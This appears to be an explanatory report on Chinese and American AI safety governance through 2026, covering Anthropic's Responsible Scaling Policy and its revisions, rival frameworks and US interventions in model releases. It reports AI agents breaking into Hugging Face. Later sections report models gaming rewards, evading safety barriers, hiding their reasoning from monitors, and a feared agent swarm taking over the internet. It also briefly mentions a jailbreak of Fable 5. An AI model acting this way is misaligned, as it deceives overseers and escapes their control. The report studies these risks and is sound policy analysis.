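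Several groups then competed to become China's national safety institute. Institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the national one. The government avoided choosing between them. CnAISDA, which launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT.

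The association cannot make a developer submit a model for testing or delay a launch. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do. In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. An official from the NDRC, the state economic planner, has confirmed that the government backs the association, but its exact status is unclear. Singer and colleagues conclude that its main job is to represent China abroad, and that the government supports it largely to gain a place in international discussions.

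CnAISDA's influence over companies has been modest. In July 2025 it hosted a renewed version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek signed the first version but not the second.

Its members may have had more effect on official thinking. Singer and colleagues suggest that Xi's April 2025 speech on AI reflected the members' ideas. But broad membership can weaken a warning. Zeng co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), to which CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax contributed. It names crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It concludes that catastrophic risks are still too poorly understood and need "forward-looking assessment". However, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment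 wherever the damage might be irreversible, which is more than Chinese registration requires.

### Who pays

In China, state institutions employ most safety researchers. Concordia AI identified 28 key groups in frontier AI safety, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Ministries and local governments support this work largely through salaries, laboratories and general research grants, so safety spending is difficult to separate from other spending.

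Researchers outside these institutions have few sources of funding. Nick Corvino, writing in ChinaTalk in October 2026, described them as having "basically no money". Chinese donors gave social organisations and Red Cross bodies 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023, including 14.6 billion yuan for scientific research, but EconoTimes points out that these figures do not show how much, if any, went to AI safety. Foreign foundations cannot easily make up the shortfall, because Chinese law requires them to register an office or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account. Fangcun's volunteers evaluated DeepSeek's model in three weeks, but they could not sustain a long research programme without pay.

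American developers pay for safety research by their own staff, who can study unreleased models and use the company's computing power. Some have also funded outside researchers. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling very capable AI. Philanthropy is unusually important in the United States. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. It had earlier joined the federal National Science Foundation in a $20 million programme on safe machine learning. The largest American technology companies spend far more than these sums on building AI.

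Researchers who depend on a few donors may avoid ideas that those donors find unpromising. Transformer reports that the policy analyst Anton Leicht wants the field to diversify its funding before a new wave of philanthropic money arrives. Chinese researchers will probably receive little of that money, although ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* noted in May 2026 that Coefficient Giving was hiring grantmakers with a China background.

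The EU funds research on trustworthy AI through its general research programmes, which cover subjects such as fairness and reliability as well as catastrophic risk. Its most targeted spending supports enforcement. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing general-purpose models, including their potential for weapons development, cyberattacks and loss of control. Britain has put public money directly into alignment research. Its Alignment Project, a £15 million fund open to researchers worldwide, offers grants of up to £1 million and free cloud computing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*.

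Yao and Xue have proposed a far more ambitious standard. In a 2024 *Science* paper with Bengio and other scientists, they argued that companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, a target that China's national plans do not set.

### What the publication counts show

Chinese researchers are publishing more on frontier safety. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote roughly one in ten. Comparing single months is unreliable, however, because researchers often finish papers in time for conference deadlines. AI research of all kinds is also growing, so safety may not be taking up a larger share of the field.

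Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory compared countries using a much broader definition of safety research, which includes older subjects such as making models reliable and explaining their decisions. It found about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022. Roughly 40% had American authors, 18% European and 12% Chinese. China was therefore well behind, at least before ChatGPT. These shares cannot be combined with Concordia AI's monthly counts, which cover a narrower subject and a later period.

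Counting papers also understates company research. An American developer that finds a way to stop its model from deceiving testers may use the method without publishing it, while a Chinese university group will usually publish even a smaller advance.

### Whether public money changes the topics

Public funding seems to have changed research topics less than one might expect. Chinese scientists have built tests for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation that resemble Western tests. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, have produced a frontier-risk benchmark. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a step towards safe AI. Researchers in all three jurisdictions read the same papers and often attend the same meetings, so they tend to worry about similar things whoever funds them.

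The larger difference in China is between public institutes and companies. Asia Society found in July 2026 that commercial laboratories largely left loss of control out of their priorities, while some safety institutions were giving it more attention. Without public institutes, China would probably have had much less research on loss of control, since its companies showed little interest and its independent researchers had little money. In the United States, companies and donors were already paying for such work, so extra public funding might add less.

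Public institutes also differ in how much they disclose. Shanghai AI Laboratory named the models it tested, whereas CAICT anonymises most of its results. CAICT relies on companies to volunteer, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. State funding alone therefore does not determine how independent a laboratory is.

### Whether the findings reach companies

In its first year, the laboratory's framework had little visible effect on commercial developers. Companies seldom published safety results for their models, and AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments had met them by October 2025.

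Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the best evidence that this has begun to change. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access over the internet, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is close to what Tse and colleagues recommend for a model in the yellow zone, and they use it as an example. But three Z.ai employees helped write their framework, which came out after the release, so the company may have shaped the guidance as much as it followed it.

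DeepSeek's adoption of the red lines in December 2026 is better evidence of the laboratory's influence, because DeepSeek did not help write the framework. But it adopted them voluntarily and applies them only to models in its upper two tiers.

Zhou's standards group could give the laboratory's work more force. At its first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to consider recognising each other's test results. If the group turned the red lines into a national standard and the CAC used it in registration, companies would have to test for dangers they can now ignore. The group's other leaders, who come from bodies concerned with cybersecurity, policing and industry, would first have to agree that these dangers deserve priority.

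## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and other company safety frameworks

The red lines that DeepSeek adopted follow a method American companies have used in their safety frameworks since 2023, in which a developer whose model shows a dangerous ability does not proceed until it has the matching safeguards. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, published the first such policy when no law required one. In February 2026 it dropped the part that applied regardless of what its competitors did, and that September its chief executive asked governments to help slow the whole industry.

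### Why a company wrote its own rules

In 2023 no government required developers to test for abilities that could cause a catastrophe. China's new rules dealt with content, the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and the White House had only voluntary promises from leading companies. The idea of tying specific precautions to a model's abilities came from the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a non-profit testing group now called METR. Anthropic (2023) credited both in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September. The British government was promoting similar policies ahead of its Bletchley Park summit that November. Anthropic welcomed this in *Responsible Capability Scaling* and described its own policy as a unilateral step.

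Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had wanted a rule that would force its growing staff to finish safeguards before a launch and that rivals would copy. It also expected some later precautions to be beyond any single company, so the policy relied partly on the hope that governments would see the danger by then and coordinate those precautions.

### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic aimed the policy at catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put its then-current model, Claude 2, at level 2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and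 textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to test models during training for dangerous abilities, such as guiding someone through making a pathogen. It had to run the tests every time "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Anthropic planned to set the tests to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute short of being dangerous. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold increase between tests, the tests should have given a warning before a model became dangerous.

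Level 3 called for two sets of safeguards. Before training the model further, Anthropic needed security that would probably stop criminals from stealing the weights and would make theft expensive even for a state. Before anyone else used the model, expert testers had to try and fail to get seriously useful help with weapons from it.

If a test gave a warning before the security measures were ready, Anthropic had to pause training. It could resume if closer study showed that the test had been too conservative, but only after writing a new test and updating the policy. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and senior executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

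Version 1.0 made little allowance for competitors. Anthropic would ignore what other companies' language models could already do when judging how much danger a model added, because counting them would start a "race to the bottom". DeepSeek's December 2026 policy does the opposite, ranking each model against its rivals. Anthropic did keep an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe. In that case, Anthropic would consult governments and might loosen its restrictions substantially.

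Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and judged the results. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. The policy left level 4 undefined. In its announcement, Anthropic admitted that level 4 might require assurance methods that researchers had not yet worked out.

### The Seoul commitments

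OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. They agreed to set red lines for risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those lines. They also agreed to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. The Chinese commitments of December 2024 did not include red lines.

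The commitments made one company's practice an international expectation, but no one was assigned to check compliance and there was no penalty for failing to comply. Meta published its first framework just before the Paris deadline, about 17 months after Anthropic published its own, so the deadline probably had some effect. The British and South Korean governments set the deadline and publicized the commitments, but the companies decided what their frameworks said.

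### How the pause commitment changed

Anthropic loosened its testing procedure before it changed the pledge. In October 2024 it replaced fixed tests with a broader argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also dropped the sixfold margin and lengthened the interval between full assessments to six months, because the shorter interval had forced teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define the tests for each level before its models reached the level below.

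In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft of the model. That is plausible, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first applied level 3 protections to a model. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained its core promise, a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

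Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, replaced that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares the original policy with version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
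|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to hold back | Whenever a model's abilities outrun the required safeguards | For a "highly capable" model, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
| What counts as safe enough | Required measures for each level | A strong argument that the risk is low, with the method left open |
| Role of competitors | None, except in an extreme emergency | Part of the conditions for a delay |
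| Information for the public | Test results after launch, where possible | Regular risk reports and a list of safety goals |
| Outside scrutiny | Outside experts help design and run some tests | Independent review of some risk reports, and a yearly check on procedure |

If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case for safety. This promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions and to delay until it can make a strong case too.

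The commitments do not include a promise to delay in the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in circumstances the commitments do not cover, but this only describes its attitude, and nobody could show that it had broken it.

The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promise further. A model qualifies if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model would not qualify just because it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. For models with that ability, Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025.

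Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, it turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed the policy's thresholds. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before such studies could finish. Second, Washington had moved towards competitiveness and growth, so the government help that Anthropic counted on in its 2023 policy had not come. Third, some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

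Anthropic knew in 2023 that it might be unable to meet the higher levels, and it promised to pause if that happened, so the difficulty of the safeguards does not by itself justify the change. The case for version 3.0 depends on the further claim that the world could become less safe if Anthropic paused alone, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledges had not yet arisen.

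In its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI leaves open whether rewriting the policy will do more good than harm. It thinks this depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it will not keep. It values the new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

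### What other companies do about a careless rival

OpenAI had already said in its April 2025 update that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had actually changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

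Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework has a broader exception. The company describes some of its precautions as recommendations for the industry, and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The framework does not list steps the company must take before relaxing them.

Meta's framework of the same month had no explicit competitor clause, but a rival's conduct could still affect how Meta applied it. Meta said it would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes it had identified and Meta could not make it safe. Once a rival had released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own model no longer uniquely enabled the catastrophe. DeepSeek's ranking of models against each other has the same weakness.

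OpenAI's clause is the easiest to hold a company to, because outsiders can see whether it has made a public admission. The clause's future is uncertain, though. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting the framework after the break-in.

### Does competition wear the rules down?

Critics of self-regulation argue that companies keep voluntary rules only while the rules do little harm to their business. A company that delays a model loses customers, revenue and sometimes staff to competitors that don't, and its managers can rewrite the rule whenever the loss becomes too great. The competitor clauses can also let weaker safeguards spread between companies. If one developer skips a safeguard, OpenAI may relax its own, and a third company can then cite both to justify doing the same.

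Anthropic's rewrite is good evidence for this argument, since the company most committed to the method dropped its unconditional pledge and gave competition as a main reason. Still, companies have made real sacrifices. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release in 2026. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI acknowledged that the pause hurt its competitive position. Voluntary rules seem able to produce limited delays, but none has yet made a leading American developer fall far behind.

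Defenders reply to the critics that a careful company that stops alone lets a careless one take the lead, loses the ability to study the strongest models, and may lose its influence with governments. The arithmetic partly supports this. If the next developer is three months behind, a year-long pause by the leader delays the most advanced AI by only about three months, and for the other nine months another developer decides how to use it.

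This reasoning can justify almost any release as long as a worse competitor exists, and the company applying it profits from the release. It also leaves out the leader's own effect on the race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He believes a "race to the top" makes up for this. When recruits tell a rival that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he says, the rival almost always becomes more interested in that practice. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 and of bioweapon filters to other companies fits his account, though neither practice required a rival to give up a major model.

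Both sides of this dispute can agree that a rule applying to every developer would remove the dilemma. Only governments can impose such a rule, and in autumn 2026 several company leaders asked for something close to it.

### The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

OpenAI became more cautious in the summer because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI announced stronger monitoring, alignment work and security. Constantin reports that the monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

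On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework called for stronger safeguards at this level, and the company prepared to release Astra with them.

In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter urging the US government to create ways to control the pace of AI development, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. OpenAI's chief scientist said in September that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed.

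In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weaker models of the time, but that an extra year or two now would let them study the dangerous behaviour directly.

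His plan had three steps, and Anthropic could take only the first on its own. First, it would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Anthropic wanted the US government to waive antitrust law for this step, since competitors that jointly restrict their development may be breaking it. The third step was coordination with China and other authoritarian states, as far as anyone could verify it.

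Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same day that his company would match Anthropic, and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with the call. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also lists Google's leaders as supporters of a coordinated slowdown. None of these statements was a promise to stop. Amodei wrote in his November essay that halting AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

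### Why both governments refused

President Trump answered within two days, telling reporters on 13 September that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. The next day he called the risks a hoax and efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also said that a strong and smart president was enough of a guardrail.

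Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on the same day as Trump's post, saying that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, adds that Chinese state media presented the proposal as American containment and that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

Amodei had made it easy for Beijing to refuse. In the same essay, he warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips, as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. A Chinese official could agree with his warnings about rogue agents and still reject a plan that asked China to slow down while it was behind. The refusal is therefore weak evidence about how seriously Beijing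 takes loss of control. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, said Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on frontier model safety. However, the two countries had not agreed even on which models to test or what role governments should have.

Trump's refusal shows more about his priorities, because the proposal came from his own country's companies and would have preserved its lead. But by November Amodei was praising the White House for moving towards an incident hotline with China and for a voluntary accord that encouraged outside evaluators. He had also turned his plan into an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments and audits and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

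### Doubts inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 24 November the news site Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Madison Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

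The sources blamed two developments. First, developers train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety barriers. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If the sources are right, company thresholds are vulnerable to models that defeat safety tests, a problem TC260 described in September.

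The report's sources are anonymous, its "many" could mean a small share of two large workforces, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. But neither company's reply, as Mills reports it, disputed the central claim. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

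Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face break-in, which unreleased models carried out, supports this. An internal model can also help train its successor, and a launch veto like China's would not apply to it.

### Where the concern comes from

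In the United States, the White House had already obtained voluntary safety promises from leading developers in July 2023, but researchers at Anthropic and a small non-profit turned concern about catastrophic risk into detailed company rules. In China, scientists at universities and public institutes raised the concern, while commercial developers said little. In both countries, many of the people who raised it worked closely with advanced models or studied them for a living. Those people work at companies in the United States and largely at public institutions in China, which may explain more of the contrast than any difference in how seriously governments and companies take the danger.

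Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's letter was "self-serving editorializing" by a company trying to keep a vanishing lead. That explanation fits the request for chip controls, which would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors far more than Anthropic. But it doesn't explain why employees urge their own company to stop training models, or why OpenAI decided to spend a fifth more on computing for monitoring. Commercial interest probably influenced the executives' requests more than it caused the fear behind them.

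The record also doesn't support a simple contrast between the two systems. A government that plans its AI industry and one that mostly leaves it to companies rejected the same proposal on the same day, both with their rivalry in mind. Among companies under the same American government, Anthropic wrote a framework long before Meta did. Industry direction left worried people at some companies free to act on their concern early, but they had no authority over other companies. Anthropic could invite evaluators into its own offices in September, but it needed the US government's help to agree with OpenAI on a limit to how fast they develop AI.

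## How Washington came to intervene in model releases

By the time Amodei asked governments for help in September 2026, Washington had made Anthropic switch off two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of a third. Fourteen months earlier, the same administration had promised to remove obstacles for the industry. The companies stayed largely the same, so this change can provide better evidence of the effects of state direction than a comparison between China and the United States. It is still imperfect evidence, because the models also became much better at cyberattacks during those months.

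The government relied on a different kind of authority almost every time it acted.

| Action | Legal power | Risk the government cited |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation of Anthropic, February 2026 | Two laws on supply-chain risk | Anthropic's ability to influence models the government uses |
| Executive order, 2 June | The president's authority over federal agencies; voluntary for developers | Cyberattacks |
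| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export controls | Use by foreign military intelligence |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, 26 June | None; OpenAI agreed to a request | National security in general |
| White House accord, 29 September | None; companies made a pledge | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, misaligned models |

### The AI Action Plan and CAISI

In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule on exports of AI technology. Officials argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. According to R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*, the plan contained more than 90 policy goals and served as a roadmap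 for private companies to win a race against China and other rivals.

Catastrophic risk was a small part of the Plan. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, praised a section where the administration accepted that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", for example through cyberattacks. The summary in *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, also lists biosecurity measures and research on how models work internally (interpretability).

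The Plan assigned CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to test frontier models for these dangers. The Biden administration had created CAISI as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot order a company to submit a model or delay a launch. Federal policy in 2025 therefore offered developers an outside technical assessment but left release decisions to them.

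### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first serious clash was over how the military could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Defense Department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In February 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of government systems.

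Courts have reached conflicting conclusions about the designation. In August a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, so Anthropic can win one case and remain excluded under the other. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

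The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Commanders have reason to worry about a supplier that could change or restrict a tool during an operation. But developers rely on the same ability to fix problems they discover in a closed model after launch. If other agencies adopt the court's reasoning, they could consider a supplier less reliable the more control it has over its models.

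Anthropic kept its limits on military use and refused to give in to pressure to remove protections from its technology, according to The National (2026). However, the dispute made such limits less effective. In May the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so it does not depend on any one developer's terms. These agreements do not prove that the suppliers have given up their own limits. But every developer has now seen the consequences a refusal can have, and one company's limits will not stop the military from using another company's model for the same purpose.

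### Anthropic withholds Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Mythos publicly because the model was so capable at cyberattacks. No law or official had required this. The company gave access to a small group of trusted partners, including large technology companies and banks, and Fortune (2026) reports that it added another 150 organisations in early June.

Anthropic voluntarily gave up sales by withholding the model, but this left a private company to choose which banks and technology firms could use the best available tool to find their own weaknesses and which had to wait. Officials had good reason to want a say in that choice, whether or not they agreed with withholding the model.

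### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a model before other trusted partners received it, while the signed version allows up to 30. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm that compared the two texts, reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Developers therefore helped set the limits of the government's new role, as Chinese companies did by helping to draft their registration standard.

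The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates a voluntary procedure:

- Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyberattacks.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
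- The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners.
- The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The order rules out using any of this as the basis for a mandatory licence. Google and Microsoft had already agreed in May to give the government access for national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

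For cyberattacks, this is a sensible way to use a state's advantages. Agencies with secret knowledge of attacks can judge a model's skill better than most outsiders. The order also creates a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which makes a month's head start more useful to defenders.

The threshold depends only on cyber capability. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, or that resisted shutdown, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role, although BGR points out that the May draft had left the commerce secretary out of the consultation.

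CAISI's public role shrank further within days. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, and that some in the administration wanted the traditional security agencies to lead national security work on AI. On 9 September a coalition asked Trump, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), to release the voluntary framework that agencies had prepared under the order. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy is harder to justify for the procedure, because other companies and foreign governments would need to know it to copy or criticise it.

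### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public shortly after Trump signed the order. It had limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, while Mythos 5, a more powerful version, remained restricted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), company staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours before launch trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities.

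On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer because it saw no other way to comply. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including any who worked on the models' safeguards.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department often sends such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers, but Just Security calls this one's breadth unprecedented. The Harvard Law Review found the legal basis odd because Lutnick cited a rule on exports for military intelligence. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he warned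 of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models.

This legal reason did not fit the problem very well. If Fable's safeguards were broken, an American criminal could have taken advantage as easily as a Russian officer, yet the letter gave the government no direct power over American users. Americans lost access only because Anthropic had to shut the service down for everyone.

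Members of Congress also questioned the process. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked what the factual basis for the decision was and whether Commerce had followed the legal requirements for consulting other agencies and the public. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

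Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable to read specific code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without it. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

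These accounts conflict on whether the workaround gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere, which is the most important question. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the workaround. But its claim about other models was specific enough for outsiders to check, while Lutnick's letter, by Anthropic's account, gave no details of the government's concern. If the danger was as great as officials suggested, it is also surprising that the government helped test the safeguards before launch and did not stop the release.

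In late June, Lutnick allowed a limited group of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to a letter reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

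The suspension had several effects on safety practice. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds, how broad that ability is, and how easily someone could discover the jailbreak or turn it into a weapon. Anthropic also started a programme for outside researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and promised designated government partners earlier access to future models that significantly advance capabilities.

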